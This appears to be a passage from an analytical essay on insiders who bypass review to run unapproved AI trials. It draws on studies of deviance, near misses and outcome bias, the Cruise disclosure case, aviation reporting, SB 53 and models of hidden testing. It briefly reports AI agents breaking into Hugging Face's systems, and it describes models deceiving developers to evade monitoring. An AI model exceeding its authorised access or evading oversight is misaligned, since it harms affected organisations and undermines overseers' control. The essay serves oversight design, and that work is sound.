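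Thousands of sales showed that customers would buy the display, but, like the success of Johnston's rolls, they came too late to justify the decision. Hewlett-Packard could have given House a prize for the product and separately investigated why its market study had been so wrong.

Israeli official bodies disagreed about a more recent military case. Shukla and Kark (2020), in *Now You Do It, Now You Don't*, recount that Brigadier General Daniel Gold pressed ahead with the Iron Dome missile-defence system in 2005 without full authorisation. Israel's State Comptroller criticised the unauthorised work, but Gold received the Israel Defense Prize in 2012 for leading the project. The prize would probably influence an ambitious officer more than the criticism would.

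### How managers respond to disobedience

Few companies formally reward defiance, so an employee's manager usually decides how to respond to it. In *Leaders' responses to creative deviance*, Lin, Mainemelis and Kark (2016) studied 226 pairs of managers and employees at two advertising firms in China. They examined whether managers forgave, rewarded, punished, ignored or manipulated employees who had kept working on a forbidden idea, and how those employees behaved afterwards.

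A manager's forgiveness or punishment affected how much creative deviance the employee engaged in later, while rewards, punishment and manipulation affected later creative performance. The study did not find that rewards affected later deviance, which is some evidence against the idea that rewarded employees go on to defy more orders. But it followed each employee with their own manager and did not measure what colleagues learned from watching, and the main worry about House's medal is its effect on colleagues.

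How far the employee had deviated and how much the manager supported creativity also combined to influence whether the manager forgave, rewarded, punished or ignored the behaviour. Peng, Cheng and Wong (2026), in *Embracing Creative Nonconformists and Promoting Them May Require Leaders' High Control Appraisals*, suggest that leaders may need to feel in control before they will promote such employees. Two employees who break the same rule could therefore face different consequences. A lab could reduce this inconsistency by having someone outside the team decide the penalty for an unsanctioned trial, preferably before anyone knows the result.

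### Do the findings apply to AI labs?

None of these studies surveyed people who build AI models, and most looked at work where failure mainly costs the employer money. A company that tolerates 20 hidden projects at $50,000 each loses $950,000 if 19 fail, and one good product can easily pay that back. An unsanctioned trial of an AI model can harm people outside the company, who get no share of the profits from successful trials.

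Criscuolo and colleagues define bootlegging as not violating society's norms, which excludes the most worrying behaviour. In practice, bootlegging can come close to violating those norms. The Neptune engineers gave members of the public a handmade product that their managers had rejected, and a product that people eat or put on their skin could have hurt someone. Depending on what the engineers told the testers, this could be either ordinary market research or a small version of Halford's hotel-room injections.

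The reason for a refusal also matters. Mainemelis assumes that when a manager orders an employee to drop an idea, nobody can know whether the order is correct. That is fair for a new display screen with an uncertain market, where House was betting against a sales forecast. But a safety reviewer may refuse because a test has already found something dangerous, or because nobody has yet run the test that would find it. An employee who goes ahead anyway overrides evidence of harm or prevents people from collecting it.

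Research on unethical pro-organisational behaviour is a closer match for trials that endanger outsiders. The term means breaking ethical norms to benefit one's employer, typically by acts such as hiding a product's faults from customers. Researchers had assumed that the main motive was loyalty to the firm. *The Role of Self-Interest in Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones), cites recent evidence that self-interest may play a larger part. If so, an insider's sincere belief that a trial will help the company is a poor reason to relax the rules, because the same person may also be hoping for a promotion. The behaviour's effects on the people who engage in it are less clear. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) conducted a meta-analysis, *Unethical pro-organizational behavior and actors' work attitudes, behaviors, and performance*,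 because earlier studies had not reached a consensus.

Some of the Neptune findings probably carry over to AI labs, where researchers can also use early results to persuade a sceptical manager and can see whether colleagues who bypass approval are punished. The effect sizes are unlikely to carry over, because a pet project at Neptune took hours of hidden work each week, whereas an engineer with access to a finished model could run an unapproved demonstration in an afternoon.

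A survey of AI lab staff would need to give people who admit to serious violations better protection than Neptune's did. One established method is to have each respondent privately flip a coin, answer "yes" if it lands heads, and answer truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is an admission, but researchers can still estimate the overall share. If 55% of respondents answer "yes", about 10% have run an unsanctioned trial. The coin flips make the estimate less precise, so even with 1,000 respondents the margin of error would be about six percentage points. The question would also have to specify a trial that needed approval and had not received it, or the answers would include harmless pet projects, as Neptune's survey did.

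## Near misses: experiments on judgment and records of concealment

A survey could show that an engineer ran an unapproved trial, but probably not how close the trial came to causing harm, because the engineer may not know. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but, by luck or late intervention, did not. Nobody is hurt, so it is easy to mistake for a safe run.

### Why a near miss looks like a success

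Suppose a reviewer thinks a system is equally likely to be a good one, which develops a dangerous fault in 1% of runs, or a bad one, which does so in 20%. After one clean run, the probability that the system is good rises from 50% to about 55%. If a fault appears but by luck causes no harm, the probability that the system is bad rises to about 95%. A director who hears only that nobody was hurt can't tell which kind of run occurred and may find either reassuring.

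People make a similar mistake even when they know luck was involved. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a fictional project manager. Under time pressure, the manager had launched an unmanned spacecraft without investigating a possible design flaw or holding a peer review. Some participants read that the mission succeeded. Others read that the flaw caused a problem after launch, but the spacecraft kept transmitting because it happened to be aligned favorably with the sun. In a third version, the alignment was unlucky and the mission failed.

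Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and the manager whose mission failed significantly lower. The manager made the same decisions in all three versions, including skipping a review. An insider whose unsanctioned trial nearly ends in disaster could therefore be received about as well as one whose trial succeeds.

Dillon and Tinsley also used a simulated Mars rover to test whether near misses change what people do next. Participants decided each day whether to drive the rover, knowing that a severe sandstorm might wreck its wheels. Everyone saw the same failure data, but one group also read that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. Dillon and Tinsley later wrote in the *Harvard Business Review* that a severe storm was 95% likely on the day in question and had a 40% chance of destroying the wheels, which makes the risk of losing the rover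 about 38%. Three quarters of the near-miss group drove on, compared with 13% of the others.

Dillon and Tinsley concluded that near misses made people feel safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. They considered whether the near-miss group had sensibly inferred that the 40% estimate might be too high because the rover had survived several storms, but found that this did not explain the results. If Dillon and Tinsley are right, giving a director an accurate failure rate may not be enough to correct the impression left by a lucky demonstration.

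### "It held" and "it almost failed"

A near miss can also make people more careful, depending on how they interpret it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the later danger and took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more likely to take precautions. The experiments covered evacuating a house before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and drilling for oil in deep water, and the participants varied in how much they knew about the hazards.

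If a few trees happen to divert a mudslide away from a house, the owner might conclude that the house is in a safe place or that only the trees saved it. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls an event seen the first way a resilient near miss and one seen the second way a vulnerable near miss. Dillon thinks the difference lies mainly in how dangerous the event feels, not in how likely people think it is to happen again.

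The same choice would arise in an AI lab. If a model in an unapproved trial tried to send customer data to a stranger and failed only because the network was down for maintenance, the engineer could truthfully report either that no data left the company or that only the maintenance prevented it. The second report is much more likely to get the problem fixed, but an engineer who wants to prove that the model is ready has a strong incentive to write the first. Levandowski, for example, described the 2011 Camry crash, which nobody reported, as a source of data.

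Most of these experiments asked people to imagine a situation, and behaviour in real emergencies is less consistent. Dillon describes a 1998 study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of two hurricanes in 1996. Many South Carolinians evacuated for the first, Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. When Fran approached later that year, the researchers looked for a "cry wolf" effect but found that the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor role in people's decisions. A warning that turns out to be unnecessary isn't quite the same as a risky decision that happens to work, but the result is a reason not to expect every near miss to make people complacent.

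Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University and researchers at Georgetown University studied the safety data of 64 commercial airlines from 1990 to 2007, according to The Enterprise's *BYU study airlines don't learn enough from near miss incidents*. The airlines improved after their own and other airlines' accidents, but they learned from near misses only when the signs of major risk were obvious. Madsen told The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016) that airlines pay more attention to near misses than any other industry does. If he is right, an AI lab probably overlooks more of the harmless-looking near misses than airlines do.

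### Blaming bad luck and rewarding good luck

Managers may show outcome bias towards an insider even when they know everything the insider knew beforehand. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports the classic experiments on this bias. In the first, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decided to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man whose heart condition had forced him to stop working. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it.

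The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched pairs of cases, success raised the rating by 0.70 points, even though the students knew the odds and had been told to evaluate the quality of the thinking. Each student saw both versions of every case, and many remembered and repeated their earlier answer, which probably made the effect look smaller than it was.

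Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) avoided that problem in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* by showing each of 692 online participants only one version of the heart case. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when it failed, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology experiment. When the patient made the decision, the difference was 0.77. Even the 44 participants who said that outcomes should not count rated the decision higher when the operation succeeded.

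The replication is much stronger evidence than the original that the bias exists, because it had many more participants and the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. It is weaker evidence of how large the bias would be elsewhere, because it used a single medical scenario. The decision in that scenario was also reasonable, and participants rated it slightly positively even after a failure, so the replication didn't test how much a good result would improve opinions of a plainly reckless trial.

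It is sometimes fair to use an outcome as evidence about the decision behind it. Baron and Hershey give the example of drawing cards from a deck, where an observer learns about the deck from each draw only if they don't already know how many cards are red. Outcomes are more useful as evidence, they add, when decision-makers have a motive to deceive the people evaluating them. An insider who has bypassed review may well have such a motive, so a bad result is a good reason to ask what the insider knew and left out. The question still applies after a good result, although Baron and Hershey note that people seldom investigate decisions that turned out well.

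Aiyer and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people show less outcome bias if they first think about the decision-maker's intentions. That might not work well for unsanctioned trials, because the insider's intentions are often good. It would be better to ask people what evidence of safety the insider had on the day of the trial.

### What Cruise told regulators

The case of Cruise, a self-driving car company owned mostly by General Motors, involves some misjudgment and some concealment of an event in which a woman was badly injured. Investigators recorded in unusual detail what the company knew and what it told the people who could stop it. The injury means the event was not a near miss, and Cruise's driving was not an unsanctioned trial, because the company had California permits to run cars with nobody inside.

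On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The Nissan's driver fled. The robotaxi braked but hit her and stopped with her underneath. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. The car was supposed to pull over after a side impact, so it set off again and dragged her about 20 feet at up to roughly 7 mph.

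Cruise met city, state and federal officials the next day. California's DMV later said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, that it learned of the dragging from another government agency, and that it received the full footage from Cruise ten days after the meeting. Cruise said that it had shown the DMV the whole video. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented information about them.

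Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, reviewed more than 200,000 documents, and published its report in January 2024. It found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the meetings on 3 October. Cruise's staff had planned to play the full video without explaining what it showed. In several meetings, a poor internet connection probably stopped officials from seeing it clearly or completely, and nobody from Cruise told them that the car had dragged the woman.

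Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to deceive them. It also found that Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed their car, not the Nissan, for the original collision. The Nissan did hit the woman first, but that doesn't excuse Cruise for leaving out what regulators most needed to know, which was what its own car did next.

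The omissions differ in how deliberate they look:

- In the meetings, Cruise tried to play the full video. Its silence about the dragging was very poor disclosure, but someone planning to hide the dragging would hardly have chosen to show a recording of it.
- Cruise kept giving reporters an account without the dragging after its leaders knew about it. This was at least a choice to let the public believe something incomplete.
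- Cruise's written crash report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, also left out the dragging. No bad connection can explain a gap in a written report.

The written report had the most serious legal consequences. In November 2024, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, in a deal that let it avoid prosecution if it met certain conditions. The admission came about ten months after Quinn Emanuel's report and is hard to reconcile with the law firm's finding on intent. Cruise's admission against its own interest should carry more weight than the conclusion of a law firm it was paying, even though a company may accept harsh wording to settle a case.

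Cruise also paid NHTSA $1.5 million for incomplete reporting and California's Public Utilities Commission $112,500. The three payments come to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a business on which General Motors spent more than $10 billion. Losing the permits did Cruise far more damage. It stopped driverless operations nationwide, recalled 950 cars, cut about a quarter of its staff and dismissed nine executives. Its chief executive resigned. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing cost and competition.

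Cruise lost its permits within about three weeks because the DMV had the power to suspend them and another agency had seen more of the evidence. Most AI labs hold no equivalent permit, and usually no second agency has a copy of a lab's logs.

### How aviation collects near misses

American aviation has a way to learn about near misses from the people involved in them. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

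The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could take away their licences, so since 1976 the FAA has paid NASA, which cannot punish them, to run the system. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send their reports to NASA, whose analysts look for hazards, remove identifying details, and put the reports in a public database. They date-stamp the part of the form that identifies the reporter and return it as proof of filing.

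The FAA may not use the report as evidence in an enforcement case unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, it can still find that the person broke a rule, but it will waive the fine or licence suspension if the person filed the report within ten days of the violation or of becoming aware of it, and had not been found in violation in the previous five years. The violation must also have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.

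A federal appeals court interpreted that last condition strictly in *Ferguson v. NTSB* (1982), ruling against an airline captain who had landed a Boeing 737 at the wrong airport in Wyoming. He plainly had not meant to, but he had failed to use the navigation aids that would have shown him where he was. The court contrasted someone who turns suddenly and knocks over a cup of coffee with someone who leaves the cup on the edge of a table. The second person doesn't intend a spill but has chosen to risk one, so the spill isn't inadvertent.

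An insider who knowingly runs a trial without approval has made a much clearer choice than the captain did. Under aviation's rules, that insider would get confidentiality but no waiver of punishment. An engineer whose manager wrongly said the board had approved the trial would have a good claim to the waiver, as would a colleague who joined in without realising anything was wrong.

The exclusion makes sense because if a report cancelled the penalty for a deliberate violation, an engineer could plan the demonstration and the confession together. But it also gives the engineer a reason to keep quiet about anything dangerous that happened during the run. A lab could reduce that problem by still punishing the bypass, but less severely if the engineer promptly reports what went wrong and much more severely if they hide it. It could also fully protect colleagues who report what they saw.

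The system has collected more than two million reports, and NASA sends alerts when reports reveal an urgent hazard, such as a confusing chart or a faulty part. This is good evidence that people will report mistakes when they trust the recipient. Flying became much safer after 1976, but aircraft, training and collision-warning equipment also improved, so it is harder to say how many accidents the system has prevented. Because reporting is voluntary, we can't tell from the number of reports how common an error is. The airlines in Madsen's study had this system from 1990 to 2007, the whole period studied, and still failed to learn from near misses that looked harmless.

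### What AI developers have to report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is one of the first laws to require reporting of AI incidents. Developers of the most advanced models must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority. Large developers that fail to report face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects some employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks.

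Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true, which means an event such as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
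- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

Only the last of these can cover a near miss, and it depends on what the model does. None depends on whether a person had permission to run the model. If an engineer demonstrated an unapproved model to a director and nearly caused a disaster, SB 53 would usually not require the lab to report it.

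The law's limits became obvious when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026. The state said the event did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) adds that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents days later, and that none of them triggered the law. Under the law's definitions, only the provision on deception could have applied, because the break-ins apparently injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage. That provision requires both deception of the developer and a materially higher catastrophic risk, and breaking into another company's computers doesn't necessarily involve either.

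OpenAI disclosed the event anyway, and on 21 August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. It wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for potential serious incidents. Constantin notes that OpenAI defines those incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The change would close the gap that the Hugging Face incident exposed, and it might cover some near misses because the definition includes conduct that *could* cause harm. It would not cover an unsanctioned trial in which a model nearly harmed people in some other way.

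An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have imposed a broader reporting duty, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and signed the narrower SB 53 the following year. SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report certain events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including serious failures of technical or administrative controls. An insider getting around a review gate could have qualified if the model was dangerous enough. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Pho's publication, Mission Local, that Newsom should have accepted the original.

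If a broader duty required labs to report every blocked network request, officials would struggle to find the serious cases, and companies might stop looking for minor ones. Aviation deals with this partly by keeping two channels, one for compulsory notification of accidents and one for voluntary, protected reports of everything else. SB 53 is closer to the compulsory channel. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on advanced AI that include incident reporting. In November 2026, Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* still listed getting the government enough information on serious incidents among the things California needed to do.

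Any such law also depends on how quickly a company notices an incident. OpenAI's published incident reports give separate dates for an event and its discovery. One event took place on 17 June 2026, and the company had discovered it by 13 August, up to 57 days later. If SB 53 had applied and OpenAI had discovered the event on 13 August, the 15-day limit would have run until 28 August, 72 days after the event. This delay arose in work that OpenAI had approved. An engineer who runs a trial in secret may also keep it out of the records that the company searches for incidents, and then the 15 days might never begin.

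## Why a demonstration persuades and pays: formal models and reported lab incentives

An engineer who keeps trials out of the records also makes their results hard to interpret, because a director who watches one good run can't tell whether it was the first attempt or the only success in twenty.

### What one good run is worth

Suppose the director thinks the system is equally likely to be ready or unready. A ready system succeeds in 90% of runs and an unready one in 50%. If the engineer announces a single run in advance and it succeeds, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives:

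P(ready | success) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 64%

A failure would have lowered the probability to about 17%, so the engineer took a real risk by announcing the run.

Now suppose the engineer runs the system five times in private and shows the director only the best run. A ready system produces at least one success in five with probability 1 − 0.1⁵, or 99.999%. An unready system does so with probability 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 96.9%. Either kind of system would almost certainly have given the engineer something to show, so the success barely changes the odds:

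P(ready | best of five succeeds) = 0.99999 / (0.99999 + 0.96875) ≈ 51%

The director sees the same thing in both cases. A director who doesn't know about the other four runs will be 64% confident when the evidence supports only 51%.

If the engineer had reported all five runs, five successes would have raised the probability to 95% and four to 68%, while three would have lowered it to 19%. By hiding the failures, the engineer withholds most of what the director could have learned from the runs.

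Announcing the run in advance doesn't help if the engineer picks an easy task. If ready and unready systems both manage the chosen task 99% of the time, a success leaves the director's estimate that the system is ready at 50%. Pronto's drive across the United States had this weakness, because the team kept to the left lane to avoid merging.

### How many clean runs it takes

Ruling out rare failures takes far more evidence. If a system fails with probability f in each independent run, the probability of n runs without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for f gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n clean runs. The bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

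This is why ruling out a 1% failure rate takes about 300 clean runs. After 30, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 10%. The shortcut doesn't work for very few runs, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 95% for a single clean run like the engineer's.

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If R is the chance of getting through one mile without a death and C is the desired level of confidence, the number of miles a fleet must drive without a death is:

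n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Showing with 95% confidence that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers would take 275 million failure-free miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the same confidence level, TuSimple's 80 driverless miles could rule out only failure rates above about one per 27 miles.

The 275 million figure assumes that nobody dies during the test, and cars that sometimes kill people need much longer tests. Kalra and Paddock calculated that it would take 8.8 billion miles to estimate a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20%. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a fleet would need 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating that they were safer. If they were only 5% safer, it would need 215 billion. For a 20% lower rate of reported injuries, the equivalent figure is 161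 million miles, because injuries are more common than deaths.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before selling cars, and would also need simulations, focused tests of hardware and software, and pilot studies. Waymo has since gathered much more road evidence than was practical for a fleet of 100 cars. By September 2026, it had driven 271 million miles without a human driver, according to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026). It now drives more than 4 million miles a week, enough to cover 275 million miles in under 16 months.

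Waymo (2026) compared its first 220 million miles with human driving in the same areas and found 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries, or 47 fewer crashes. That works out to about three such crashes for its cars, when human drivers would have had about 50. Luck is very unlikely to explain a gap that large. But with only about three crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 82% to 99%, even if the estimate for human drivers is exactly right.

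Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have pointed to these small counts and to Waymo driving only on city roads it has already mapped. Critics also want more independent evaluations. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes one independent study, covering about 50 million miles, that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The study used a different measure, but it supports the claim that the cars crash less.

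An AI lab can often run a model thousands of times overnight, so its engineers have less excuse than a carmaker for relying on a few runs. Three thousand runs without a failure would put the upper bound on the failure rate near 0.1%. But that bound applies only to tasks like the ones tested, and the model may behave differently when customers give it other tasks.

### Why it matters what a hidden run costs

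The hidden runs in the first example cost the engineer nothing. *Strategic Private Experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Schulte, 2014) models what happens when each run has a cost. An agent wants a decision maker to say yes, whether or not yes is the correct answer. The decision maker initially believes there is a 50% chance that yes is correct, and will say yes only if that probability reaches some threshold above 50%.

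The agent gains U if the decision maker says yes, and can run as many private experiments as they like at a cost of c each. Each experiment gives the right answer with probability p, which is more than 1/2 but less than 1. The agent can hide results but can't fake them, and the decision maker can't see how many experiments the agent ran.

If experiments are free (c = 0), no number of favourable results will persuade a rational decision maker. The agent would keep experimenting until enough succeeded, whether or not the system was ready, so the successes prove nothing. If experiments cost something, an agent with an unready system may see several failures, become pessimistic and give up. A success is then informative because some agents with unready systems would have stopped before getting one.

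How much a success proves depends on U/c, the number of experiments the reward would pay for. Suppose p is 7/8 and the decision maker asks for one success. An unready system succeeds in one run out of eight.

- If U/c is 4, the agent tries once and gives up after a failure. A success raises the decision maker's belief to 87.5%.
- If U/c is 6, the agent will try a second time. A success raises belief to about 81%.
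- If U/c is 8 or more, the agent continues until something works. A success leaves belief at 50%.

A successful run is therefore weaker evidence when it comes from someone with more to gain. The decision maker can compensate by asking for more successes, which makes an agent with an unready system more likely to give up. But if the decision maker can look at no more than N successes, persuasion becomes impossible once U/c reaches N/(1 − p). A director with time for three demonstrations could learn nothing from an agent whose reward was worth 24 or more runs.

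Another run of a finished AI model might cost a few dollars, while a successful demonstration could lead to a promotion or a product launch. The ratio of the insider's gain to the cost of a run, U/c, could easily be in the thousands, so a director who reasoned like Felgenhauer and Schulte's decision maker would largely ignore private demonstrations. Directors who are impressed anyway probably aren't thinking about the runs they didn't see. If a lab punished unapproved runs, insiders would risk more with each one, and any remaining demonstrations would be somewhat better evidence.

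Private testing can leave the decision maker at least as well off as public testing. Herresthal, in *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, found that this happens when an adviser and a decision maker disagree strongly enough about which errors are worse. Herresthal notes that a company required to publish every trial may run fewer and leave its regulator with weaker evidence. Felgenhauer and Loerke (2017), in *Bayesian persuasion with private experimentation*, let the sender design each experiment. In their model, private testing persuades less often than public testing but gives the receiver better information.

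These results give good reason to doubt that more disclosure always improves decisions. They hold only if the decision maker knows that failures may be hidden and is suitably sceptical. They also concern only the quality of the final decision, not any harm the hidden tests do to other people.

### How reviewers set the bar

Reviewers can judge a demonstration much better if they know how much testing took place. If a log lists five runs and the engineer presents one success, they can assume that the other four went badly.

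Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, model an informer, such as a drug company, who pays for research and wants approval from an evaluator. They assume that the evaluator sees each result as it arrives. They note that the outcome would be the same if the informer saw the results privately, provided the informer could prove them and the evaluator knew how long the research had lasted. In Felgenhauer and Schulte's model, the decision maker doesn't know how long the research lasted.

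The evaluator gains G from approving a good system, loses L from approving a bad one, and gets nothing from a rejection. If q is the probability that the system is good, approving it breaks even when qG = (1 − q)L, which gives a cutoff of:

q̂ = L / (G + L)

If a bad approval does four times as much harm as a good one does good, the cutoff is 80%.

Henry and Ottaviani then compare three ways to organise the decision. In the first, the informer can ask for approval only once, and the evaluator must answer yes or no. The informer stops testing as soon as q reaches 80%, so the evaluator gets just enough evidence to break even. If half of all systems are good, research costs almost nothing and nobody minds waiting, the evaluator approves every good system and a quarter of the bad ones.

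In the second arrangement, the evaluator can send the informer back for more data. The evaluator doesn't pay for the research, so the bar for approval rises above 80%. But the higher bar makes the informer give up sooner when early results are disappointing, so some good systems are never approved.

The third arrangement is better for both sides. The evaluator commits at the start to a fixed bar, above 80% but below the one they would otherwise insist on, which encourages the informer to keep testing. The reviewers in the hypothetical case had made no such commitment. If they had told the engineer on the first day which results would be enough, the engineer would have had less reason to go around them.

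### Rewarding what is easy to measure

A lab can also create the temptation through the way it pays people. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider a homeowner who hires a building contractor. The contractor divides effort between careful work, t₁, which the homeowner can't measure, and finishing on time, t₂, which the homeowner can. Pay is a fixed sum β plus a bonus at rate α on the measured result x:

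pay = αx + β

The contractor is willing to work up to a certain number of hours without a bonus and doesn't mind how those hours are divided. The job is worth nothing to the homeowner if the contractor does no careful work (t₁ = 0).

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best bonus rate is then zero, even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk. With any positive bonus, an hour spent on speed earns more than an hour spent on care, so the contractor puts every hour into speed. With fixed pay, the contractor has no reason to refuse when the homeowner asks for a sensible mix of the two. At an AI lab, successful demonstrations and launch dates are easy to track, while it is hard to measure how carefully someone looked for a dangerous fault.

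This extreme result depends on extreme assumptions. Real engineers usually care about doing good work, and a small bonus for demonstrations would not make them abandon safety altogether. A bonus may even help if the two tasks support each other. For example, better logging built for a demonstration also makes faults easier to find. But the model is probably right about the direction of the effect, as Uber found with its measures of progress.

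Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that an employer should put the tasks that are easiest to measure into one job and the rest into another, and give stronger incentives only in the first job. A lab that followed this advice would pay its readiness reviewers a fixed salary and keep them off the teams that build demonstrations. Uber, by contrast, had one manager both run its road tests and judge their safety.

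### When a bypass pays

None of these models includes an insider deciding whether to break a rule. A simple condition can describe that choice. The insider gains from an unsanctioned trial if:

sB > (1 − s)dP + λH

The left side is the trial's chance of success, s, times the reward, B. On the right, the insider incurs a penalty, P, only if the trial fails and the lab detects it, which happens with probability d. H is the expected harm to everyone, and λ is the share of it that falls on the insider. The condition assumes that managers forgive a bypass that goes well, as outcome bias would lead them to do.

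Suppose an engineer has a 90% chance of success and would gain $50,000 in pay and promotion. The lab detects 30% of failed trials, and getting caught would cost the engineer $200,000 in lost earnings. The trial also has a 1% chance of causing $10 million of damage, so the expected damage, H, is $100,000, of which the engineer bears 2%. The left side is $45,000, and the right side is $8,000 ($6,000 from the risk of getting caught and $2,000 from the engineer's share of the damage). The engineer can therefore expect to gain $37,000 from a trial with an expected damage of $100,000.

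| Remedy | Term it changes | Engineer's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | | $37,000 |
| Detect every failed trial | d rises from 30% to 100% | $23,000 |
| Double the penalty | P rises to $400,000 | $31,000 |
| Make the engineer bear more of the harm | λ rises from 2% to 10% | $29,000 |
| Contain the trial so it can do less damage | H falls to $10,000 | $38,800 |
| Have the director choose a harder task on the day | s falls to 50% | −$7,000 |
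| Give no credit for unapproved demonstrations | B falls to zero | −$8,000 |
| Punish detected bypasses even if they succeed | (1 − s)dP becomes dP | −$17,000 |

Better detection does little to deter the engineer in this example because the lab punishes only failures, and the engineer expects to fail 10% of the time. Punishing successful bypasses too makes the expected penalty ten times as large, even if the lab still catches only 30% of bypasses. Labs may find this hard to adopt because managers would have to discipline someone who has just given them good news.

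Containment slightly increases the temptation, because the engineer has less to fear from an accident. It is still well worth having, since it prevents $90,000 of expected harm and adds only $1,800 to the engineer's gain.

Faster review would make waiting for approval more attractive. The condition assumes that an engineer who doesn't run the trial gets nothing, but one who waits may still be rewarded. If approval would soon bring an 80% chance of the same $50,000, waiting is worth $40,000, more than the $37,000 from going ahead without it. Waiting is worth less when review is slow or unpredictable.

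The dollar figures are invented, and few insiders would do this calculation. Many also act from pride or a sincere belief that the system is ready. Overconfidence makes the problem worse. If the engineer believes the chance of success is 90% when it is really 50%, the trial looks $37,000 better than doing nothing but is $7,000 worse.

### Reported pressure to launch

Journalists have reported the kind of pressure that would raise B. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had shortened safety testing of GPT-4o to about a week to meet a May launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before testing began. OpenAI said that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test new models, compared with months previously. OpenAI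 replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient.

OpenAI's reply is partly right. By the rule of three, the number of runs matters more than the number of weeks, and automated tests can complete many runs in a day. But they check mainly for problems that someone has already thought of. One person who tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

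Former employees have made broader complaints. Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team working on the control of very advanced AI, left for Anthropic in 2024 and accused OpenAI of letting safety "take a back seat to shiny products" (Nolan, 2025, *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*). He had seen the company from the inside, but he was also joining a competitor.

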